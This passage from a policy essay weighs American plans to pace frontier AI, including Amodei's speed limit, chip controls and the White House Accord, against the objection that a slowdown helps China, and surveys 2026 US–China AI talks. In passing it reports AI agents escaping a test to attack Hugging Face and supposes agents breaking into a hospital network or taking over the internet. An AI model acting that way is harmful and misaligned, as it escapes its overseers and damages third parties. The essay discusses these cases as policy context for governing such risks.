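| None | 12 months | 1 month | 0 |
| Half | 10 months | 3 months | −0.3 |
| All | 8.9 months | 4.1 months | −0.5 |

The leader loses six months of progress in every case. A fully dependent follower loses three months, so the law slows development abroad as well as at home, and the leakage rate is negative. The lead still shrinks because the follower loses less time than the leader. A dependent follower can't overtake the leader, but it can get much closer, and customers and generals who care about the gap will see it narrow.

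By this reasoning, a law that delays release does less to help Chinese developers catch up than one that delays training. If American developers must test a finished model for three months before selling it, Chinese developers wait three more months for its answers, while the Americans keep developing the next model in private. Customers would still have to wait, and the law would not address dangers that arise inside the company.

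Nobody knows how large d is. Followers learn from published methods and from knowing that something works, as well as from models' answers. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. That speed suggests that either the example helped a great deal or DeepSeek was already close. DeepSeek, in turn, published R1's training method and techniques for using less memory, and developers everywhere have borrowed from them. A country that contributes its own methods would keep making progress even if the leader stopped.

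Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power limits this independence, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that produce new methods. If so, chip controls make Chinese developers more dependent on copying, which raises d and makes an American slowdown safer. The controls also give those developers a stronger motive to copy.

### Amodei and Huang

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to sell China no powerful chips and no equipment to make them. The company's case is partly about authoritarian power, but it also argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

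Huang argues that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The investment commentator Castellano similarly argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026) that the controls give captive customers to a Chinese chipmaker that could never have beaten Nvidia on quality, and that it can spend their money on improving its chips.

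Both men have a financial stake in the controls. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic loses customers to cheap Chinese models and buys the same scarce chips that Chinese developers want.

On the evidence so far, Huang's mechanism is real but slow. China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before 2022, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them, so selling China more chips would not have made it give up on making its own. Chinese factories still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Over ten years Huang could easily be right, and a safety law that relied on controls would then depend on a shrinking lead. Over the next two or three years, the period most of the American safety debate is about, Amodei has the stronger argument.

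His argument also has a gap, because a lead over China does not relieve an American developer of competition from other American developers. Under its own policy, Anthropic promises a long delay only when no other developer will soon have a comparable model, and chip controls don't hold back OpenAI or Google. American companies have raced each other throughout the four years of controls. The controls can let the country be more cautious without falling behind China, but getting any one company to be more cautious would take a mandate that applies equally to its American competitors.

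### Effects on leakage and on rivalry

Chip controls help a domestic mandate most by protecting the country's technical lead. They also make it harder for a developer to escape the mandate by moving abroad, since a country with looser rules may need an American licence to get chips. They do much less to stop customers from leaving over price. An American company can download Kimi K3 and run it on American chips, and no export rule applies to that use.

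However, controls on chips and model outputs may lead China to regulate its own developers less, as Zhang argues, and laxer rules in China increase leakage from stricter ones in America. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Beijing has kept its own controls on content throughout, and its interest in catastrophic risks grew in 2026 even as the chip dispute worsened. Controls on chips and model outputs also strengthen the belief that the two countries are in a race, which opponents of American safety rules cite as a reason not to have any.

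My own reading of the balance would be too confident if it came with a number, but the direction seems fairly clear.

Controls probably reduce leakage from a delay of a few months, because they slow the rival more than they provoke it. They can't make a delay of a year or more safe while smuggled and rented chips keep reaching Chinese developers. The November rule should test this better than the past four years did. If rented chips matter as much as Chinese executives say, Chinese models in late 2027 should be further behind than Kimi K3 was.

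## American plans to slow frontier AI and the objection about China

In the autumn of 2026, American executives, officials and legislators proposed several plans to slow frontier AI or supervise it more closely. The plans range from a voluntary accord among six companies to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). All of them would bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. Opponents of a slowdown, including President Trump, argue that it would let China win.

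### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed plan in two parts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei wanted this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

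Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because competition law may forbid some of this coordination. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify the others' compliance.

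Chinese developers therefore enter the plan only at the last step, and until then Amodei would hold them back by other means. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the September essay calls for tighter chip controls. Stan quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. That is awkward, but countries can combine pressure with negotiation, as the United States and Britain did with Japan over bank capital.

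On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for an American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes several of them at length. Congress could enforce some against a Chinese developer by making them a condition of sale, but not all:

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Could the US enforce it in Beijing? |
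|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Only if the developer wants to sell in America |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or a licensed tester | Yes, for models on sale in America |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | No |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | No |
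| Pacing the frontier | Improve safety and security in step with capabilities, or face a block on training or release | Only for release in America |

The newest idea is a speed limit. The law would bar anyone from using a new model to make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule governs work inside the laboratory, so inspecting a finished model would not show whether its developer had complied. An American cloud company asked to host a Chinese model could test it for dangerous abilities, but not for how its makers had used the previous one.

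A company could still sell the new model during the wait, so few customers would have a reason to leave, whereas a compulsory delay for testing might drive some away. The wait would instead reduce the company's technical lead. The rule also has a gap, because if the new model went on sale during the wait, a Chinese developer with a fraudulent account could use it for AI research while the company that built it could not.

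Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. A strict reading of the markets-bind account implies that investors punish every unilateral act of caution, so the shares should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and two weeks may be too short a wait for investors to mind.

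Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid secretive decisions. The June order that took Fable 5 offline showed why a company might ask for one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both provisions would add to the burden on American developers, though a foreign company with assets in the United States could also be held liable.

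### Support from rivals, the Accord and the ban

OpenAI published its own essay on 30 November, and Mowshowitz writes that the company also wants to pace frontier AI development. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei in September. The markets-bind account predicts such support for a rule that would slow everyone.

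Karpf is suspicious of the arrangement because he thinks an industry should not police itself, and because Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's position, but the proposed speed limit would bind the leader first and most often, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists what pacing requires beyond agreement among some companies. The industry must decide what to limit, which could be capabilities, computing power or the share of resources that goes into new models, and then find a way to check compliance. The government must remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refuses to take part. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains.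 He was talking about American companies, but a Chinese developer at the frontier would leave the same risk.

The Trump administration chose a lighter approach. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

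Audits and board oversight don't by themselves slow a company down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All six signatories are American, so the Accord leaves out every Chinese developer, but it gives Chinese rivals very little advantage. That advantage would grow if the commitments became stricter and binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give them legal force.

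The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is at the other extreme. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the Congress that begins in January.

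A ban of this kind depends on foreign governments far more than Amodei's speed limit does. Congress can forbid anyone to build a superintelligent system in California and can bar the import of one, but it can't stop a company in Hangzhou from training one except by cutting off its chips. An open-ended pause would also outlast any lead the United States has ever had. The bill's supporters can reply that a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it, so a country gains nothing by building it first. That argument supports a worldwide ban, which an American ban would achieve only if China followed.

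### The case that a slowdown helps China

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay on social media, saying that whoever wins AI, wins. A week earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the president as unmoved even after progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

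Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks a country could win the AI race by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that the plan would rule out American competitors to Qwen, because it requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw published weights.

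That is a fair criticism of any rule requiring recall. But China built its lead in open models while the United States had no such rule, so a slowdown can't have caused it. Leavy's concern about superintelligence is harder to answer.

Suppose AI systems are about to take over most AI research. The first country to reach that point would improve its systems faster than its rival, so a lead of a few months might grow. It could then use those systems to find flaws in the other country's networks or to design weapons. If American developers waited and Chinese developers did not, the same dangerous technology would still arrive almost as soon, from companies with fewer legal duties on catastrophic risk. The United States would have given up its influence over how the technology developed and gained very little safety.

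This version of the objection depends on China refusing to slow down, not on customers switching. Someone could support the 60-day wait worldwide and still oppose it for America alone. China's first reaction suggested that it would refuse. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, and the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

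Amodei accepts much of this. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage from the September essay in which he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if the projects avoided those dangers, they might dominate democracies militarily. He and the president disagree about how cautious the United States can safely be, but much less about what would happen if it fell behind.

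### Rules against domestic harm

In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the common argument that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. He points out that nobody makes this argument against the Clean Air Act, because American power stations harm Americans and the Act reduces that harm. Laws against fraud, libel and trespass already apply to AI companies, whatever China does. Sunstein would add an AI regulatory commission that goes somewhat further than those laws, for instance to protect property or computer security.

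He is clearly right about harms of this kind, because a rule against dangerous chatbot advice protects everyone who does not switch to a foreign app.

Extinction is a harder case, because Americans would die whether an American or a Chinese laboratory caused it. Sunstein offers part of an answer in his discussion of climate change, where he argues that cutting American emissions helps Americans even if no other country cuts its own, since each tonne adds to the damage. Something similar could hold for AI if each developer adds its own chance of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one group does is 19%. If an American law halves the American risk, the total falls to 14.5%, even if China does nothing.

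However, the American law might also raise the risk from Chinese developers, by leading them to hurry or by putting them ahead at the most dangerous moment. In this example, the law does more harm than good if it raises that risk above about 15%. Nobody knows whether a delay of a few months would have an effect that large. It seems unlikely for a rule that delays a developer by two weeks, and quite possible for one that delays it by a year.

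In a reader comment on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon objected that the analogy with emissions fails if AI is a winner-take-all race. Emissions do damage gradually, so a small cut brings a small benefit, but a small delay in a race with one prize could change nothing or could change who wins. Reardon added that the current debate is mostly about rules strict enough to guard against extinction, and that these are the rules that would affect the race.

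Sunstein partly anticipates the objection by recommending his commission only if it can avoid regulation "that endangers US interests". Critics of a slowdown believe it would endanger those interests, so they can use his own condition to argue against one. Sunstein has shown that China's inaction is a bad reason to have no AI regulation at all, but not that the United States should unilaterally slow its most advanced developers.

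He also suggests that domestic regulation may prompt other countries to act. The American ban on foreign bribery did so, but it took twenty years, which is a very long time in AI.

### Whether winning the race would bring security

Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that leads in AI last and that giving up regulation makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that when two countries weaken their rules because they fear each other, both become less safe. In the short term, he argues, unregulated models give adversaries tools for information warfare. Later, they give many more people the means to make biological weapons. In the long run, countries that race without safeguards deploy AI systems they cannot control.

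Abiri's point is strongest for safeguards on models that anyone can use. A foreign intelligence service can open an account with an American company under a false name, so a filter against writing malicious code protects Americans from foreigners as well as from each other. The filter protects them less when an open-weight Chinese model can do the same work without one. His long-run argument also depends on China not building an uncontrollable system if America holds back. If China would build one anyway, American restraint would not prevent the disaster, though Abiri can still say that racing would not prevent it either and might bring it forward.

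Bauschard challenges the idea that a Chinese lead would be decisive. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much, and for how long. A country with better benchmark scores still has to obtain minerals, build factories and train soldiers before it can use drones. By available estimates, he writes, America has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although China might be ahead in using AI in factories or cars.

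Bauschard also finds a tension in Amodei's essay, which describes AI as a technology that may escape human control when it discusses safety, but as a weapon that obeys its government when it discusses China. Amodei could reply that nobody knows which will turn out to be true and that a sensible policy has to allow for both. But Bauschard's point counts against officials who mention only the danger of losing the race, because winning is worth much less if the resulting systems can't be controlled.

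History gives Bauschard some support. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI follows the same course, a rival that gets a better model three months earlier gains very little. Recursive self-improvement could make AI different, according to the article, but it would probably not remove the slow work of reorganising institutions around a new technology.

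The comparison is less persuasive for cyberattacks. An army needs years to equip itself with drones, but a program that finds flaws in software can be used against another country's computers on the day it is finished. A country with a lead of a few months could do serious harm, at least until the defenders had comparable tools. The value of a lead therefore varies a great deal between uses, and a government that plans to give up part of its lead for safety should look at the gap in hacking ability before any general index.

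Bauschard also sees a danger in the opposite policy, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. A very large American lead could therefore be dangerous in itself. Amodei's plan would shrink the lead through the waiting period but enlarge it through chip controls, and it is hard to tell which effect Beijing would notice more.

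### How much of the lead a wait would use

Amodei himself answers the objection by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as the three chip bills before Congress. Bauschard reports that Amodei also says democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because otherwise China would pass them.

Epoch AI's average of seven months is a common estimate of the American lead over China. Mahmood gave the same figure to a House committee in April 2026, before Kimi K3 came out. Seven months is about 213 days, so a single 60-day wait would use up 28% of the lead, and a 90-day wait 42%, if all American progress stopped during the wait.

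However, a law would impose the wait on every major new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Progress would continue during each wait, because researchers would keep using the previous model. They would lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them.

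That loss is easy to estimate. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/r) days of progress. Suppose that each new model makes research 50% faster, so that r is 1.5. In 60 days with the old model, researchers finish what would have taken 40 days with the new one, and the company loses 20 days. The table shows the share of a seven-month lead that each policy would use:

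| Wait for each new model | Once, all progress stops | Six times, all progress stops | Six times, research continues with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 39% | 13% |
| 60 days | 28% | 169% | 56% |
| 90 days | 42% | 254% | 85% |

The last column is the most realistic, but it still assumes that the lead would have stayed at seven months without the law and that Chinese developers neither wait nor slow down when the Americans do. On those assumptions, the lead at the end would be about three months with 60-day waits, about one month with 90-day waits, and six months with Anthropic's 14-day version.

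Two more detailed simulations give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both simulations use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their results are not independent. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians from wide ranges. In his simulation, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

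Under the simple formula, each day added to the wait shortens the lead by about two days over six generations. A seven-month lead would run out at a wait of about 106 days per model. That is only slightly more than the 90 days at the top of Amodei's range, and he wants an agency to be able to increase the wait substantially. If the lead is four months, as Epoch AI's comparison with open-weight models suggests, it would run out at a wait of 61 days.

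The actual loss from waiting could be smaller, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, none of which counted as significantly more capable, although that would defeat the law's purpose. But models that doubled the speed of research would increase the loss from each wait by half. Each month of lead may also matter more later, because more progress will happen in a month once AI does most of the research. The United States could then have a much larger lead in ability with the same lead in months, but a delay of the same few weeks could erase it.

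Amodei's reply therefore works for the wait he has proposed, if the lead is about seven months and the wait stays near its initial length, but not for his larger ambition. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On the assumptions in the table, gaining an extra year would require a wait of about six months for every model, which would use up a seven-month lead well before the end. Gould and Bostock also conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

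The gap disappears if the lead becomes much longer. Anthropic hopes tighter controls will secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which happens to match the year or two that Amodei wants for safety. His plan for a slowdown thus depends heavily on his plan for chips. If smuggling continues or Chinese chipmakers catch up faster than he expects, American developers could not wait a year or two without losing their lead, though they could still manage the short wait.

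Lifland draws a different conclusion from similar figures. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. But if China kept going at full speed, a complete pause would use up a seven-month lead in seven months. The Basel Accord took 18 months to get from the Anglo-American proposal to the final text, even though most of the negotiators were allies.

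## A US–China agreement on AI

American law cannot slow a Chinese developer that needs nothing from the United States, so people who blame competition for careless AI development often call for an agreement with China. In 2026 the two governments started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They have not so far agreed to limit what developers may train or release.

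### From competition to coordination

The argument that the markets-bind account leads to international coordination has five steps:

1. Competition stops a developer from being much more careful than its rivals.
2. A national law removes that obstacle among the developers it binds.
3. Some serious rivals are beyond the law's reach.
4. Those rivals put enough pressure on the bound developers to undo much of the relief.
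5. Only a rule that also binds the foreign rivals removes this pressure, and only the Chinese government can enforce such a rule in China.

Competition leaves room for some caution, as Anthropic's 14-day wait and Moonshot's removal of hacking data show, but much less room for delays of many months. It is fairly clear that a national law eases competitive pressure among the firms it binds, if the government enforces it, and that it cannot bind some Chinese developers.

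The fourth step is easier to dispute because, judging by Ramp's data on business spending, an American developer's closest rivals are American. On this view, China is mainly an excuse, and a national law would remove most of the competitive pressure.

American companies probably fear losing customers mainly to each other today, but a strict law would change that. Suppose, with invented figures, that if one company delayed alone, 90% of the customers it lost would go to other American companies and the rest would go abroad. If the law made all American companies delay, and a tenth of that 90% went abroad instead, it would remove 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pressure not to delay. If the delay were long enough to send six in ten of them abroad, the law would remove only 36% of the pressure, and the rest would come from foreign competitors.

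The word "only" in the last step is too strong, because chip controls and conditions on market access also reduce foreign pressure, though neither stops a Chinese developer from training at full speed. A rule in China would ease the pressure on American companies only if they believed Chinese companies were obeying it.

Someone who completely rejects the view that markets constrain national AI safety rules could still want a US–China agreement, because a Chinese AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans too.

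### A coalition without China

A coalition of democracies would be easier to form than an agreement with China, and Amodei's plan puts it first. But it would add few developers, since countries other than the United States and China produced only 11.3% of the notable models of 2024.

Other countries would contribute customers and suppliers. A Chinese company that could ignore the American market might not be able to give up the European, British and Japanese markets as well. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese chip factories need. A developer that wanted to escape an American rule would also have fewer places to go.

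*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests how such a coalition could work. It summarises a meeting of experts about a law the British government was then preparing. The experts thought Britain should accept credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where possible, so that a model that had passed its tests in the US would not need to repeat them in Britain. Britain would keep an emergency power over any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

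The experts also proposed free testing and safety certificates for developers of open-weight models. This might attract some Chinese companies. Moonshot, for example, could show a certificate to a foreign bank that was nervous about using its models. But a developer that expected to fail the tests would not apply.

The immediate obstacle to an agreement is the American government. At their November summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A coalition without the United States would include many AI customers but hardly any frontier developers to regulate. A coalition with the United States but not China would not slow Chinese training, although it might strengthen its members' bargaining position, as the Anglo-American proposal on bank capital did in 1987.

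### What laboratory employees asked for

The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted an international effort from the start. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support work on those tools (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

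The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and their statement commits no company or government to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause itself. They were therefore asking for something close to the verification methods that an agreement with China would need.

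### The talks of 2026

The two governments had discussed AI before, with long gaps. China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026) gives the history up to September:

| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Agreement to hold talks between governments |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First session, on risks and global governance |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
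| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreement to hold talks between governments |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Support for undefined "minimum guardrails", and for human involvement in military decisions |

Expectations for the Washington summit were low. Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026). On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Yet U.S. and Chinese officials had just held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

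At the summit, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House describe these results in nearly the same words.

The channel could be useful if, for example, a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Ohio, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. US officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing could prevent that mistake and help the hospital stop the intrusion.

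Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count under the U.S.–China alert channel and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the global head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

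Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted the November session to settle such details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people involved, predicted that the two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and how to bring in more countries. They would also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

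The American agenda was similar but softer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either side to slowing AI development.

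Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

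It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November ever met separately from the leaders. On 24 November, Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. He called the incident channel a good first step but said it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

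None of these agreements limits any developer. The dialogue and the channel are for governments to exchange information, the "minimum guardrails" have not yet been specified, and the understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, not what companies build. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

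### China's proposals

China has made more formal proposals for international AI governance than the United States has. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control and giving developing countries a larger say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. A year later Xi urged countries to build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to CCTV's summary of his speech.

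These proposals do not bind developers either, and they give at least as much weight to spreading AI as to restraining it. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, presented the initiative as part of China's work to help other countries share the benefits of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

The emphasis on sharing matters for any negotiation. Xin Qiang, an expert on American affairs at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. China would accept a limit on training only if it did not lock in those advantages, and the most obvious limits would lock them in.

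### Why an equal limit is not neutral

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to wait 60 days before using each new model for research. If the wait slows both equally, China stays seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The Chinese government would therefore see the agreement as a promise to stay in second place, even though Americans would see it as equal treatment.

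Suppose instead that both countries agree not to build AI systems above a certain level of ability. American developers would reach the limit first and stop, and Chinese developers would catch up seven months later, ending the American lead. This agreement would be much more attractive to Beijing, but much harder to get support for in Washington, where the president describes AI as a race to win.

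So the choice between a speed limit and a ceiling determines who gains, even if both make the world equally safe. Japan faced a similar problem over bank capital and won a concession that made the new standard cheaper for its banks to meet.

### The threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Washington can most directly throttle trade in the things AI developers need, such as chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. It could also restrict ordinary trade.

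A threat like this works by making refusal less attractive. In an invented example, China values winning the race at 10, losing it at 2, and an agreement that leaves it second at 4, since second place in a slow and careful world is better than losing a dangerous race. If China puts its chance of winning at p, racing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, so it refuses the agreement when p is above 25%.

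If China has a 35% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 4.8 to it and it refuses the agreement. If throttling would cut that chance to 15%, racing is worth only 3.2 and China signs. But the United States could also get China to sign by making a better offer. If the agreement were worth 5 to China, because it let China catch up somewhat or gave it easier access to chips, China would sign at 35% without any threat.

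The threat could fail if Chinese leaders put their chance of winning at 60%. Halving it to 30% would still leave racing worth 4.4, more than the original agreement. Smuggled chips would weaken the threat further.

A threat also has to be conditional. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 and tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China expects the restrictions to continue whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted. Washington could still offer to lift some of them, but the proposed ban on Blackwell sales would leave the president less to offer.

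China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. More than a year later, the two governments were still working to return shipments to appropriate levels, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A US threat to restrict trade over AI safety could cost American carmakers and farmers a good deal of money before it slowed AI training in China.

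It might also confirm the suspicion of many in China that calls for a slowdown are an attempt to preserve the American lead, a view reported in ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

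Goldstein and Salib's premise looks right, and some pressure may well be necessary, though it seems more likely to work when combined with a better offer. But the American president does not currently want the deal that the threat is meant to secure, so supporters of pacing first have to persuade the US government.

### Hostile language

Others think that Americans who want an agreement make one harder to reach by how they talk about China. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. He suggests emphasising what both countries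 stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did over nuclear arms.

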